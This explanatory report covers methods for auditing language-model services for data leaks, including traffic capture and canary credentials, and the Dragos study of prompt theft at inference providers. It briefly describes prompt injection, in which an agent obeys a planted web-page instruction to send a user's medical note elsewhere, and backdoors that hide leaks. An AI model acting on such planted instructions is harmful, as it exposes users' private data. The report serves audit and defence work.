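# Auditing Language Models for Data Leaks: Current Methods and the Lack of a Standard Test

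## What counts as a data leak, and what an auditor can see

A data leak occurs when data reaches, by accident or by design, a party that the person who supplied it, or the operator of the system, did not authorise. In a system built on a language model, the data at risk may be a question that somebody typed a minute ago or a page that the developer used for training a year earlier. An audit for data leaks tries to find out, by testing or inspection, whether any of this data reaches an unauthorised party.

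A language model is a program that continues text. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes how it works. Software cuts the input text, or prompt, into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a likely next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers the developer adjusts during training to reduce the model's errors on a very large body of text.

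A model's calculation does not open a network connection or send an email. Barberá stresses that a model is not a working system without other components, such as a user interface, and that the complete system carries more risk than the model alone. Data can therefore leave a deployment only through the software, servers and tools around the model, or in the model's output text.

### Data supplied in use and data from training

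"Data leak" can mean two things that people often confuse. Data supplied in use, such as a prompt or an uploaded file, can go to unintended destinations, or somebody can recover training data from the finished model. Either can happen without the other. A server can copy every prompt to an unauthorized third party even if the model's weights contain nothing sensitive. If a model has stored patient records word for word, somebody may be able to extract them even when it runs on a laptop with no internet connection.

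Researchers have studied some privacy risks much more than others. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classified 1,322 privacy papers published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with either memorisation, in which a model's weights store training text in recoverable form, or cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks through agents and two other topics, in which a model guesses or assembles facts about people. The count doesn't measure harm or separate memorisation from cryptography, but the uneven attention probably helps explain why auditors have more published methods for training data than for tracing where a prompt goes.

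### Four routes for one medical note

Suppose that a customer pastes a doctor's note into a health insurer's online assistant and asks whether the policy covers the treatment.

In the usual data flow Barberá describes, the app sends the note to the provider's interface, the model on the provider's servers produces an answer, and the answer comes back the same way. The provider may log both the note and the answer. A third party could intercept the note in transit if the encryption is weak, or collect it earlier through a fraudulent copy of the chat window. Stored conversations can also be exposed later. Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became readable through public links.

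That server may pass the note on to companies the customer has never heard of. The insurer may pay an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its servers and answers requests, or use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many inference providers based on price, speed or quality. The router OpenRouter says it offers more than 600 models at over 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). Each company on the path can read the entire prompt and answer, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing them, binds only the company that receives the request. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a breach at the inference provider Fireworks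 AI exposed some chats between Notion's users and Notion AI, the assistant in its note-taking app.

If the assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools such as a browser or email, the note can also leave through those tools. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, describes systems that query databases, call outside services, keep a memory of past sessions and act with a user's permissions. An agent looking for a specialist might type the diagnosis into a clinic's booking form when a postcode would have been enough. It might also open a web page where an attacker has written an instruction to send the note elsewhere, and follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. In both cases the connection to the outside site can be legitimate, and the leak shows only in the content of the message.

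The slowest route is through training, after which a model may reveal one user's text to another. By late 2025 all the major consumer chat services trained on conversations unless the user opted out, according to Mireshghallah and Li. Anthropic had switched its consumer accounts to that default in September and extended retention from 30 days to five years for people who did not opt out, while business contracts kept their protections. At OpenAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could allow a whole conversation to be used for training even after the user had opted out. If a provider trained on the note, a later user might type a similar opening and receive the rest. But providers often filter or anonymise text before training, as Barberá notes, and a model stores only part of its training text in recoverable form.

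### Four causes, and what "secretly" means for each

Many people who want an audit fear that a system secretly sends data out. The meaning of "secretly" depends on what caused the leak.

An accidental leak is secret only because nobody has noticed it. *Security event* is a notice from Together AI, an inference provider, to its customers about leaked prompts from June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company kept samples of customers' prompts in a private store for software testing, that one of its coding agents then published a credential for that store in a public code repository, and that an outsider downloaded the samples. The case also shows that causes can combine, because the agent's mistake might have stayed harmless without the intruder.

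An outside attacker can steal data without the operator or the customer knowing. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in the open-source program that runs models on the company's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests while one server processed them, including requests in the service's confidential mode. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos found attackers stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew about the theft. An auditor can't detect such a leak by asking the operator, who would honestly but wrongly deny it.

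An undisclosed practice is one that the operator set up without the customer knowing. The Chinese developer MiniMax ran a security system that extracted web addresses from some requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them, even where customers had asked for zero data retention. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Dragos named MiniMax as the company whose cloud infrastructure exposed confidential data from users who had opted out of storage. MiniMax replied that it had recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, and that it found no other sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. But a web address can itself be confidential, because many file-sharing links open for anyone who has them.

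When the model's own behaviour causes the leak, perhaps nobody knows about it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that the ordinary output of eight proprietary models carried statistical information about secrets in their prompts. A reply about insurance cover could in principle hint at a yes-or-no fact in the medical note without mentioning it, and an ordinary reader would not see the leak in the text. The experiments covered only digits and two-way attributes, and the attack assumes that the adversary can identify the model and do one-time work to learn its patterns. Somebody can also deliberately train a backdoor into a model, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so normal use will not reveal the leak.

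### What an auditor can reach

The auditor's access decides which of these leaks can come to light.

| Access | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The system's answers to prompts of the auditor's choosing | What the server does with those prompts |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model expects each next token, for instance in a suspected training record | What the server does with prompts |
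| Weights | The model's internal activity, and its behaviour after further training | The servers, and usually the training data |
| Training data | Whether the note is in the training set | Whether the model can reproduce it |
| Server logs | Requests, stored prompts and an agent's tool calls | Anything the operator did not log, or deleted |

Auditors call the top row black-box access. With white-box access, they can inspect the weights and internal activity. Grey-box access falls between the two, but papers use the term inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies it to token probabilities and partial views of a model's inner workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to server logs, prompts and records of tool calls, without the weights. An auditor needs token probabilities to look for training data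 and logs to follow the medical note to another company, so a reader told only that an audit was "grey-box" cannot tell which leaks it could have found.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because the answers to queries faithfully show how the system behaves in practice. Queries do show what text the system returns, but not whether someone has stored a copy of the prompt. Access to the weights would not reveal this either, since the model has no direct part in a leak through a provider, according to Mireshghallah and Li's classification. Barberá points out that users of a closed model rely entirely on the provider's own safeguards.

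Outsiders can overcome some of these limits without the operator's help. They can record what an app transmits from their own device, or plant canary credentials, which are unique fake secrets whose later use shows that somebody read the prompt. Moore (2026) did the latter with about two million prompts in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

### What a standard test would have to fix

Two auditors with the same access can still reach different results because they count different things as leaks. A standardised test would have to specify the definition of a leak, the procedure, the metric, the pass mark, the auditor's access and the form of the report.

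Whether MiniMax's case counts as a leak depends on the definition. Logging a web address against the customer's instructions breaks a promise, but it isn't a leak if the definition requires data to reach another company. A single logged address is enough if the definition covers any use outside those instructions. Training on a conversation because the user clicked thumbs-up is similarly hard to classify, because the terms of service allow it but few users would say they had agreed to it.

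The procedure must specify which prompts the auditor sends, how many, over what period and under which privacy settings. If requests go through a router, it must also tie each request to a named provider. Otherwise, two auditors sending identical prompts may test different companies. Little of this work has been done for agents, and *Agents That Know Too Much* found no benchmark that runs an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy.

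The right metric depends on what the audit is asking. An auditor testing an agent can report the share of attempts in which the agent disclosed the note. For training data, *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) singles out two threats. One is extraction of the text itself, and the other is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training set. Each needs its own measure, and no formula converts one measure into another.

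Pass marks are even vaguer. Under the EDPB's opinion on when a model counts as anonymous, which Barberá quotes, the likelihood of extracting a person's data should be "insignificant", with no figure given. Commercial practice is no more exact. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). The company said it would restore the status after "appropriate assurances and validation" but gave no threshold.

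An audit report should at least state the system, the model version, the dates, the settings and the auditor's access, and should count the clean tests along with the failures. Dragos did not name the three breached providers, and by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three it removed. Some providers published their own notices, but a customer whose provider published none could not look up the result.

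### Why finding a leak proves more than finding none

One confirmed leak shows that a system can leak, but a clean result covers only the prompts, dates and settings tested. If each request leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* test requests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is below about one in a thousand. For a provider that handles a million requests a day, that could still mean up to about a thousand leaks daily.

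Real leaks also break the assumption of independence. Constantin reports that in the largest breach Dragos found, attackers took all of the stolen requests during a few short windows in late October. An auditor who sent thousands of prompts between those windows would have missed the theft. The samples that leaked from Together AI came mainly from four days in June and July. Even when a thief copies an auditor's prompt, the fake credential in it sets off no alarm unless the thief tries it.

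A positive finding also needs checking, because it may prove less than it seems to. A model that prints a plausible patient name and diagnosis may have guessed them, so the auditor has to compare its output with records that were never in the training data. Use of a canary credential proves that somebody read the prompt, but it does not show which company on the route leaked it unless the auditor sent a different credential down each path.

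## Capturing the network traffic of AI applications

An auditor without access to a provider's servers can still record what an app sends from the auditor's own device. A recording of the insurer's online assistant would show the doctor's note leaving the phone or browser, the server that receives it, and anything else the app sends with it.

### How an interception works

Most apps encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. Someone watching the network can see which server an app contacts and how much it sends, but can't read the content. To read it, the auditor routes the device's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays data between the device and the internet. An app would normally reject the proxy, because every server has to present a certificate from an authority that the device trusts, so the auditor adds the proxy's certificate authority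 to the device's trusted list. The app then encrypts its data for the proxy, which decrypts and records it before encrypting it again for the real server.

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used this method on browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions about whatever page the user has open. Their procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Start the free proxy program mitmproxy and open the browser with a new, empty profile.
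2. Install one assistant and, where it allows this, sign in with a new account, so that earlier activity can't affect the result.
3. Carry out a fixed set of actions on chosen websites.
4. Save every request and list its destination, counting a server as first-party if its domain matches the assistant's website and as third-party otherwise.
5. Search the content of the requests for details about the user, the device and the page.

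Planted text makes the last step more reliable. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the independent researcher cereblab (2026) put a unique marker in each file of a test project before running a coding assistant on it. Any marker found in the traffic could be traced to the file it came from.

The auditor also has to make sure all traffic passes through the proxy. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* reports that parts of some code editors ignored the proxy settings. The company avoided the problem by running each editor in a sandbox that forced its traffic through the proxy. In an early version of its analysis, cereblab wrongly concluded that large uploads had failed, because it had measured only one process's traffic and missed a separate upload process and any data sent straight to Google's servers.

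Inspecting an app's code can help when its traffic is hard to read. NowSecure (2025), a mobile app testing company, did this with the iPhone app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its researchers read the compiled program and used a tool called Frida to print the data passing through chosen functions while the app ran. The app had encrypted some data itself, using an outdated cipher and a key written into the code, and the researchers used Frida to see that this data was a user ID. But code only shows what an app can send, so the auditor still needs to capture traffic to establish that the app sent anything.

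Lastly, the auditor compares the capture with what the developer has declared. Some declarations are precise enough to test. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five kinds of data that Anthropic's coding assistant can send besides prompts and answers, and gives a way to switch off each one. Usage metrics, for example, should never contain code, prompts or file paths, and a safety check on web pages should send only the site's hostname. A captured request with a file path in its usage metrics would prove the declaration wrong.

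### Browser assistants and chatbot websites

Vekaria and colleagues tested ten popular assistants for the Chrome browser, each with 30,000 to 4 million installations. They ran each assistant on the same 20 websites, for a total of 200 tests. Ten of the sites were public, such as Wikipedia, and ten held private information, such as a university health portal and an email account. On each site, the researchers asked the assistant to summarise the page and then to answer a question about it.

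Nine of the ten assistants sent requests to their developer's server, and the tenth sent them directly to ChatGPT. In most of these tests the researchers had asked for a summary, so some page text had to leave the browser. The amount sent and the other recipients matter more. Harpa sent the complete page on all 20 sites, including health records and private messages. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax agency's refund page.

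The clearest leaks went to analytics companies, which have no part in producing the answer. Merlin sent the user's raw question to Google Analytics, while Harpa and MaxAI sent the page's address to Mixpanel. More reassuringly, none of the ten assistants reported ordinary scrolling and clicking when the user wasn't using them. When asked for a summary, Perplexity's assistant sent only the page's address and Perplexity's server fetched the page, so the assistant could not read anything behind a login.

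The developers' declarations did not reliably describe this traffic. Harpa's developer wrote "we do not collect or sell userdata" on its Chrome store page, although the formal data disclosure listed personal information, web history and website content. Merlin's disclosure covered personal information and location but left out website content. Perplexity declared that it collected no data, yet its assistant sent questions and page addresses to the company's server.

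Chatbot websites have the same trackers as much of the web. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 chatbots and found that they sent requests to 47 outside companies during normal chats. Of the 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain, 73 were for advertising. Only Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) analyzed the tracker traffic of 25 chatbots and found that more than 70% of it went to four companies, including Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta.

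Contact with a tracker doesn't prove that the tracker received the conversation, so *Penny for Your Prompts* searched the requests for raw prompts and chat titles. A title such as "Cover for epilepsy drugs" would reveal the diagnosis in the medical note without quoting it. The study ran only one session per configuration, so a difference between two settings might be due to chance.

### The DeepSeek app

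DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded iPhone app in late January 2025, and NowSecure published its analysis of it on 6 February. The app sent registration and device data without encryption, because its developer had switched off the iPhone's built-in protection against this. Anyone on the same network could have read or changed that data. According to NowSecure's list of the addresses the app contacted, the chat itself used encrypted connections, so the finding does not mean that prompts were sent unencrypted.

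NowSecure also found the app sending device and tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its summary warned that user data was going to servers ByteDance controlled. But the traffic leaving the phone would look the same whether DeepSeek was only renting cloud services or sharing data more widely with ByteDance, and NowSecure could not tell which it was doing (Krebs on Security, 2025).

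South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), was able to get documents from DeepSeek as well as evidence of the app's network calls. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores in February 2025 after investigators detected calls to ByteDance servers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported that the documents, which DeepSeek provided during the investigation, covered its overseas transfers. In April the PIPC announced that the app had sent the text of users' prompts, along with device and network information, to a company called Volcano.

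Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the regulator's estimate that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users. The app had about 50,000 daily users during one month of service, and multiplying that by 30 days gives 1.5 million. If the regulator calculated its estimate this way, it counted each person once for every day they used the app, so the number of different people was probably much lower.

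DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers and said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience. It also said Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance's other operations. The PIPC replied that none of this required sending prompts, and confirmed that DeepSeek had blocked the transfers from 10 April. DeepSeek also admitted it had not paid enough attention to Korean data protection law, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. After accepting part of the regulator's recommendations, it revised its privacy policy and reopened Korean downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

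### Coding assistants

A coding assistant that uses a remote model has to send it some source code, so an auditor must separate the code a task needs from everything else the assistant sends. Between July and September 2025, Chaser Systems, which sells a firewall, gave seven assistants the same tasks on a small game written in Python. Where possible, it tested each assistant with telemetry (usage data that software reports to its developer) switched off, switched on, and switched on but blocked at the proxy.

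The amount of telemetry varied widely. OpenAI's Codex contacted a single address and sent little beyond a session ID and a version number. Claude Code, on its default settings, made almost a thousand telemetry requests, containing mostly identifiers and technical details. Blocking the telemetry addresses, where possible, did not stop any assistant from working.

Switching telemetry off was less reliable. GitHub Copilot kept contacting three telemetry servers after Chaser Systems disabled the setting. Requests to two of them contained only an identifier and version details, and requests to the third contained little more than basic system information. The opt-out was broken, but these requests are not evidence that Copilot leaked code through telemetry. Cursor's Privacy Mode setting mainly concerned training, and the editor uploaded project files whether the setting was on or off.

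The best-documented case is cereblab's July 2026 test of Grok Build, a coding assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, also known as SpaceXAI. The captured traffic showed that Grok Build sent data through two channels. One carried the conversation with the model, including the files the assistant read, and transmitted a file of fake passwords without redaction. The other sent a copy of the whole project to Google Cloud storage run by xAI. When cereblab tested a 12 GB project of random files that the model never read, the model channel carried 192 KB. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, before cereblab stopped recording.

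The volume of an upload doesn't show what it contains, so cereblab told the assistant in a real project to reply "OK" without opening any files, then captured the upload and rebuilt the project from it. The rebuilt copy contained the marker from a file the assistant had no reason to open. It also contained the project's full revision history, which can include passwords since deleted from the current files. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. A commenter, wetlink, then found 339 queued uploads in the logs of another machine with an identical copy of the program. One session covered the user's entire home directory.

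Turning off the setting "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads, because it controlled only training. The findings show that xAI's servers received and stored the code, but cereblab did not claim that xAI trained on it. The Hacker News (2026) reported cereblab's comparison with similar tools, in which Claude Code and Codex sent no copy of the project. Google's Gemini assistant sent none while idle, but a usage limit cut short its test on a realistic task.

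The uploads stopped within days of publication. On 13 July cereblab tested the same version six more times and saw no uploads, because xAI had changed a setting on its server. The company said it never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded before then. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later statement in which xAI said it had respected users' choice whenever they disabled data upload and had turned retention off by default from 12 July.

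A traffic capture can confirm that uploads have stopped, but not that the company has deleted its copies. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion. xAI also offered a new privacy command, but cereblab tested it and found that it controlled how long the company kept data and did not block what the assistant sent.

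### What a recording misses

Some apps accept only certificates that their developer has built into them, a technique called certificate pinning, so the proxy fails even on a device that trusts it. Others do not run on a modified or simulated phone. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) set out to test 16 apps but could run only 13, and seven of those crashed often. Surveys of this kind may therefore collect the least data on the apps that are hardest to inspect.

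Decrypted traffic can also be unreadable. Cursor packed its data in a compact binary format and seemed to encode parts of it again, so Chaser Systems could read only fragments of some requests. An auditor who searched such traffic for the user's exact words might find nothing and wrongly conclude that no data had leaked.

The list of destinations can also be misleading. One of DeepSeek's Volcengine addresses led to a server that appeared to be in the United States and to belong to an American telecommunications company. On the web, *Tracking Conversations* found that Microsoft Copilot sent data for Clarity, Microsoft's analytics service, through its own domain. ChatGPT's website also sent analytics data to its own domain, and an auditor who counted only third-party addresses would have missed both transfers.

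An app may send too much data even to a recipient named in its privacy policy. One of the health chatbots sent names, email addresses and locations to Braze, a service that delivers push notifications. The chatbot's privacy policy disclosed this, so the transfer may not count as a leak under a definition based on the policy, but a notification service probably doesn't need all of those details. An auditor has to judge what the recipient needs, because traffic logs don't contain that information.

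Results can also go out of date quickly. Two auditors who correctly tested the same version of Grok Build a few days apart in July would have reached opposite conclusions. The Hacker News reported that a later version still contained the upload code, disabled only by a setting on xAI's servers. The company could have turned the uploads back on without an update. A single capture therefore can't show how an app will behave later if its developer controls it remotely, and an auditor would have to repeat the test after server changes that users may never hear about.

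The hardest limit of traffic capture is that it cannot track data past the first server. The auditor would record the same traffic whether an insurer's server deleted a medical note at once or passed it to ten other companies. To find out whether anyone further along read the note, the auditor needs another method, such as a canary credential.

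## Planting traceable credentials in prompts

A canary credential is a fake secret placed in one prompt and nowhere else, so anyone who uses it must have got it from that prompt or a copy. Traffic capture can follow a prompt only as far as the first server, but a canary credential can reveal what happens to the prompt after that.

Most of the public evidence from this method comes from one study, which HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, published on 19 November 2026. Constantin notes that Moore created Metasploit, a tool that security testers use to break into systems.

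### How a canary credential works

The method is older than its use in prompts. The site ai.rud.is (2026) describes how fake cloud keys were left on web servers as bait. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took one and tried it ten seconds later. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, 2026) put unique tokens on web pages to work out which scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) supply data to which chatbots.

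*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) used AWS keys, host names, links and passwords as bait in prompts. AWS is Amazon's cloud service, and a key lets a program log in to an account there. The auditor detects the use of each kind of bait in a different place. When somebody opens a link or looks up a host name, the request reaches a server that the auditor runs. A stolen password shows up as a login attempt on a test machine, and Amazon's logs record any use of an AWS key.

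The cloud keys have to look genuine to a thief. Dragos used real keys for accounts that were empty and fully logged, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. A thief who tests one gets a normal reply from Amazon but finds nothing to steal. The keys that ai.rud.is planted allowed one identity check and refused everything else.

The auditor puts each secret in exactly one request and records the prompt, time, model, router and privacy setting. Any later use of the secret can then be traced to that request.

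To test the inference provider behind the insurer's assistant, an auditor could write an invented doctor's note ending in a link to "scan results". The auditor would send one copy straight to the provider and a second copy, with a different link, through a router. If somebody opens only the second link, the auditor would suspect the router or a company the router forwarded the note to. If somebody opens both, the provider is the more likely source, because it is the only company that handled both copies. One pair of prompts is weak evidence, so the auditor would repeat the test many times.

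### Mapping the companies behind a request

This reasoning works only if the auditor knows which companies are on each route, and customers often don't know this. Dragos therefore built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard program that lists the machines relaying data between two points on the internet. KBY Technologies describes two techniques that Dragos used to get a similar list for prompts.

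The first relies on images. Many models accept an image as a web address, and some system along the route then has to download it. Dragos put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so every system that fetched the image revealed its IP address and when it did so.

The second relies on errors. Dragos sent slightly faulty requests, which a company somewhere along the route would reject. Each router passed the rejection back inside its own error message, so the final message contained layers from several companies. The researchers could reconstruct the chain by reading the layers from the outside in.

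Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify. One router was forwarding some requests to an open marketplace without telling its customers, though its operator later told Dragos that this had stopped. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

Such a map is probably incomplete, because a company that never downloads images and rewrites errors in its own words would not appear on it. An internet address can also belong to a rented cloud server, in which case it is little help in identifying who rented the server.

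### Three breached providers

Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. They exposed three breaches, the earliest of which began in mid-July. The providers handled the bait prompts alongside real customers' requests, so the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

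In the largest breach, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each key in a single request. The attackers stole every request from those windows. They tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and stored passwords, and tried to create new users to keep their access. The stolen keys produced tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. An automatic safety check would not need to add users to somebody else's account, so the attempts to do so are strong evidence of theft.

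Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. From this, Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic at the point where requests first arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this is Dragos's interpretation and not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, the provider's retention settings could not have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the settings took effect.

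In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the system.

One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers. Secrets Dragos had sent to both appeared almost immediately on one rented server. On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing program, but only to confirm that keys it already had still worked.

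### Resellers who read the prompts

Other leaks required no break-in. On an AI inference marketplace, sellers offer access to models, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers who undercut the others and used request logging to collect the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

Someone using a Mac in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same machine then tested several of the planted AWS keys. McDaniel (2026) writes in *Dragos Canary Study* that, as far as the researchers could tell, no person was involved when the secrets were tested, but the French case is a clear exception.

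Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the customer agreed to. Someone who buys from an open marketplace has agreed to send the prompt to an unknown seller, but not to let the seller try the passwords in it. One of the AWS keys that the French machine tested is a clearer case of a leak. Dragos had sent it through the router that was secretly forwarding requests to the marketplace, so a customer using that router would not have agreed to deal with the seller at all.

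Dragos did not name the marketplace. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* notes that Dragos did not say it belonged to OpenRouter either.

### The Chinese lab that opened the links

A Chinese AI lab used the bait most often. Between July and October, its systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and from roughly two in three requests that carried a no-data-collection or zero-data-retention flag. The same scraper also appeared after Dragos sent prompts to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models.

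Dragos did not name the lab in its post. According to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026), Reuters identified the lab as MiniMax on 26 November.

The timing of the visits suggests a scheduled program. The News International reports a delay of two to three days, while the Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports 40 to 130 hours. McDaniel adds that the scrapers came back on the same schedule whichever router had carried the request.

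According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, the visits came from an internet connection in Singapore. They occurred only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, and not when other companies ran MiniMax's models. If the model had caused the visits, they should also have occurred with other hosts, so the pattern points to MiniMax's servers. The same model can therefore be safe to use through one host and unsafe through another.

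MiniMax said on 24 November that its security system had opened the links to check for threats. The company deleted the addresses it had logged and disabled the system on the forwarding routes it had confirmed.

This explanation fits the delayed, regular visits. The American provider Atlas Cloud said the explanation also matched its own findings. Atlas Cloud had sent requests to MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep processing out of China. It has now stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat every secret they had submitted as exposed.

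Two other events are harder to explain as threat scanning, and MiniMax did not comment on either. After the link visits stopped on 22 October, a program running on a different cloud tried to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned. Dragos saw this only for MiniMax's models, but nobody has established who was behind it.

In the other event, someone posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so it concluded that the person who posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt.

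That conclusion may go further than the evidence. MiniMax has admitted keeping a log of web addresses, which would have been enough to find the full link from its first eight characters. The person may have been an employee looking into Dragos's complaint. The Feishu message does show that somebody could still look up the link after more than three weeks, which would matter to a customer who had asked for zero data retention, but it doesn't show that the rest of the prompt had survived.

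Dragos also recorded unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the submitted links. The researchers could not confirm that anyone there had opened them, so this is weak evidence.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter included some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of proven leaks.

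According to KBY Technologies, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said that the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found breached. Rašić wrote as if they were the same. OpenRouter said it had acted on its own investigations, and it might have removed a provider that broke its data policy but was never breached. Dragos tested widely used AI services in general, so the breached providers may not have been on OpenRouter.

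OpenRouter also links to notices from three providers: Novita, Phala and Together AI. It describes these as security announcements it has received and says that not all affected providers have published one. A listing does not mean that OpenRouter removed the provider or that the provider was one of Dragos's three.

Together AI's 21 November notice is the most useful for judging the method. The stored samples came from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. According to Faisal, the outsider who downloaded them also got five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples. Together AI's account confirms each step that a triggered canary is supposed to reveal: a company kept the prompts, and an outsider copied them and tried the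 secrets.

Novita's notice concerns requests to MiniMax models on its service. Phala published a preliminary report on an incident in November, even though it offers customers technical proof about its servers through attestation (a signed statement from a processor about the software it is running).

### The evidence on zero data retention

The study found that promises of zero data retention failed for different reasons. At the breached providers, an attacker took copies of flagged requests. At MiniMax, the company's own security system kept addresses from flagged requests. Requests also reach companies other than the one that made the promise, through resellers and undisclosed forwarding.

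The MiniMax figures also suggest that the privacy flag made little difference there. The scraper visited links from about two-thirds of the flagged requests, compared with more than half of all requests. Flagged and unflagged requests may have taken different routes, so this doesn't prove that asking for privacy attracted extra attention. To measure the flag's effect, an auditor would have to send matching prompts with and without it along the same route and compare how often somebody used the secrets.

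These results don't give a general failure rate for zero data retention. Dragos found violations at certain companies, but a provider with no triggered canaries may have kept its promise or may have stored the prompts without anyone using the planted credentials.

Customers can also misunderstand which setting they have chosen. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that one OpenRouter setting restricts requests to zero-retention endpoints and another excludes providers that may store data. Switching off training in the account settings does neither, and only avoids providers that train on prompts. Dragos advises customers to pick providers themselves and to check that a privacy setting changes where their requests go. It considers buying directly from a major provider the least exposed option, though its tests recorded large American providers fetching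 links after a request.

### When a triggered canary proves a leak

How much a triggered canary proves depends on what somebody did with the secret.

| Event | What it shows | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A system fetches a link within seconds | Something on the route processed the link | The model or a search tool needed the page to answer |
| A system opens a link days later | Somebody kept the link | An automatic security scan |
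| Somebody tries a password or key once | Somebody picked the secret out of the prompt | A security team checking whether an exposed key still works |
| Somebody uses a key to search an account and add users | An intruder has the secret | Hardly any |

Links give the weakest evidence of a leak because so much ordinary software opens them. After Dragos sent a single request to one large American provider's search service, the provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months. A search service has good reason to open a link once. The repeated visits show that the provider kept the address, but not that a person read the prompt or that another company received it.

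An incident with an innocent explanation can still be a leak. For example, a security scan three days later still uses data that the customer had forbidden the provider to store. The audit report should therefore state which kind of bait was triggered and how, instead of a single total.

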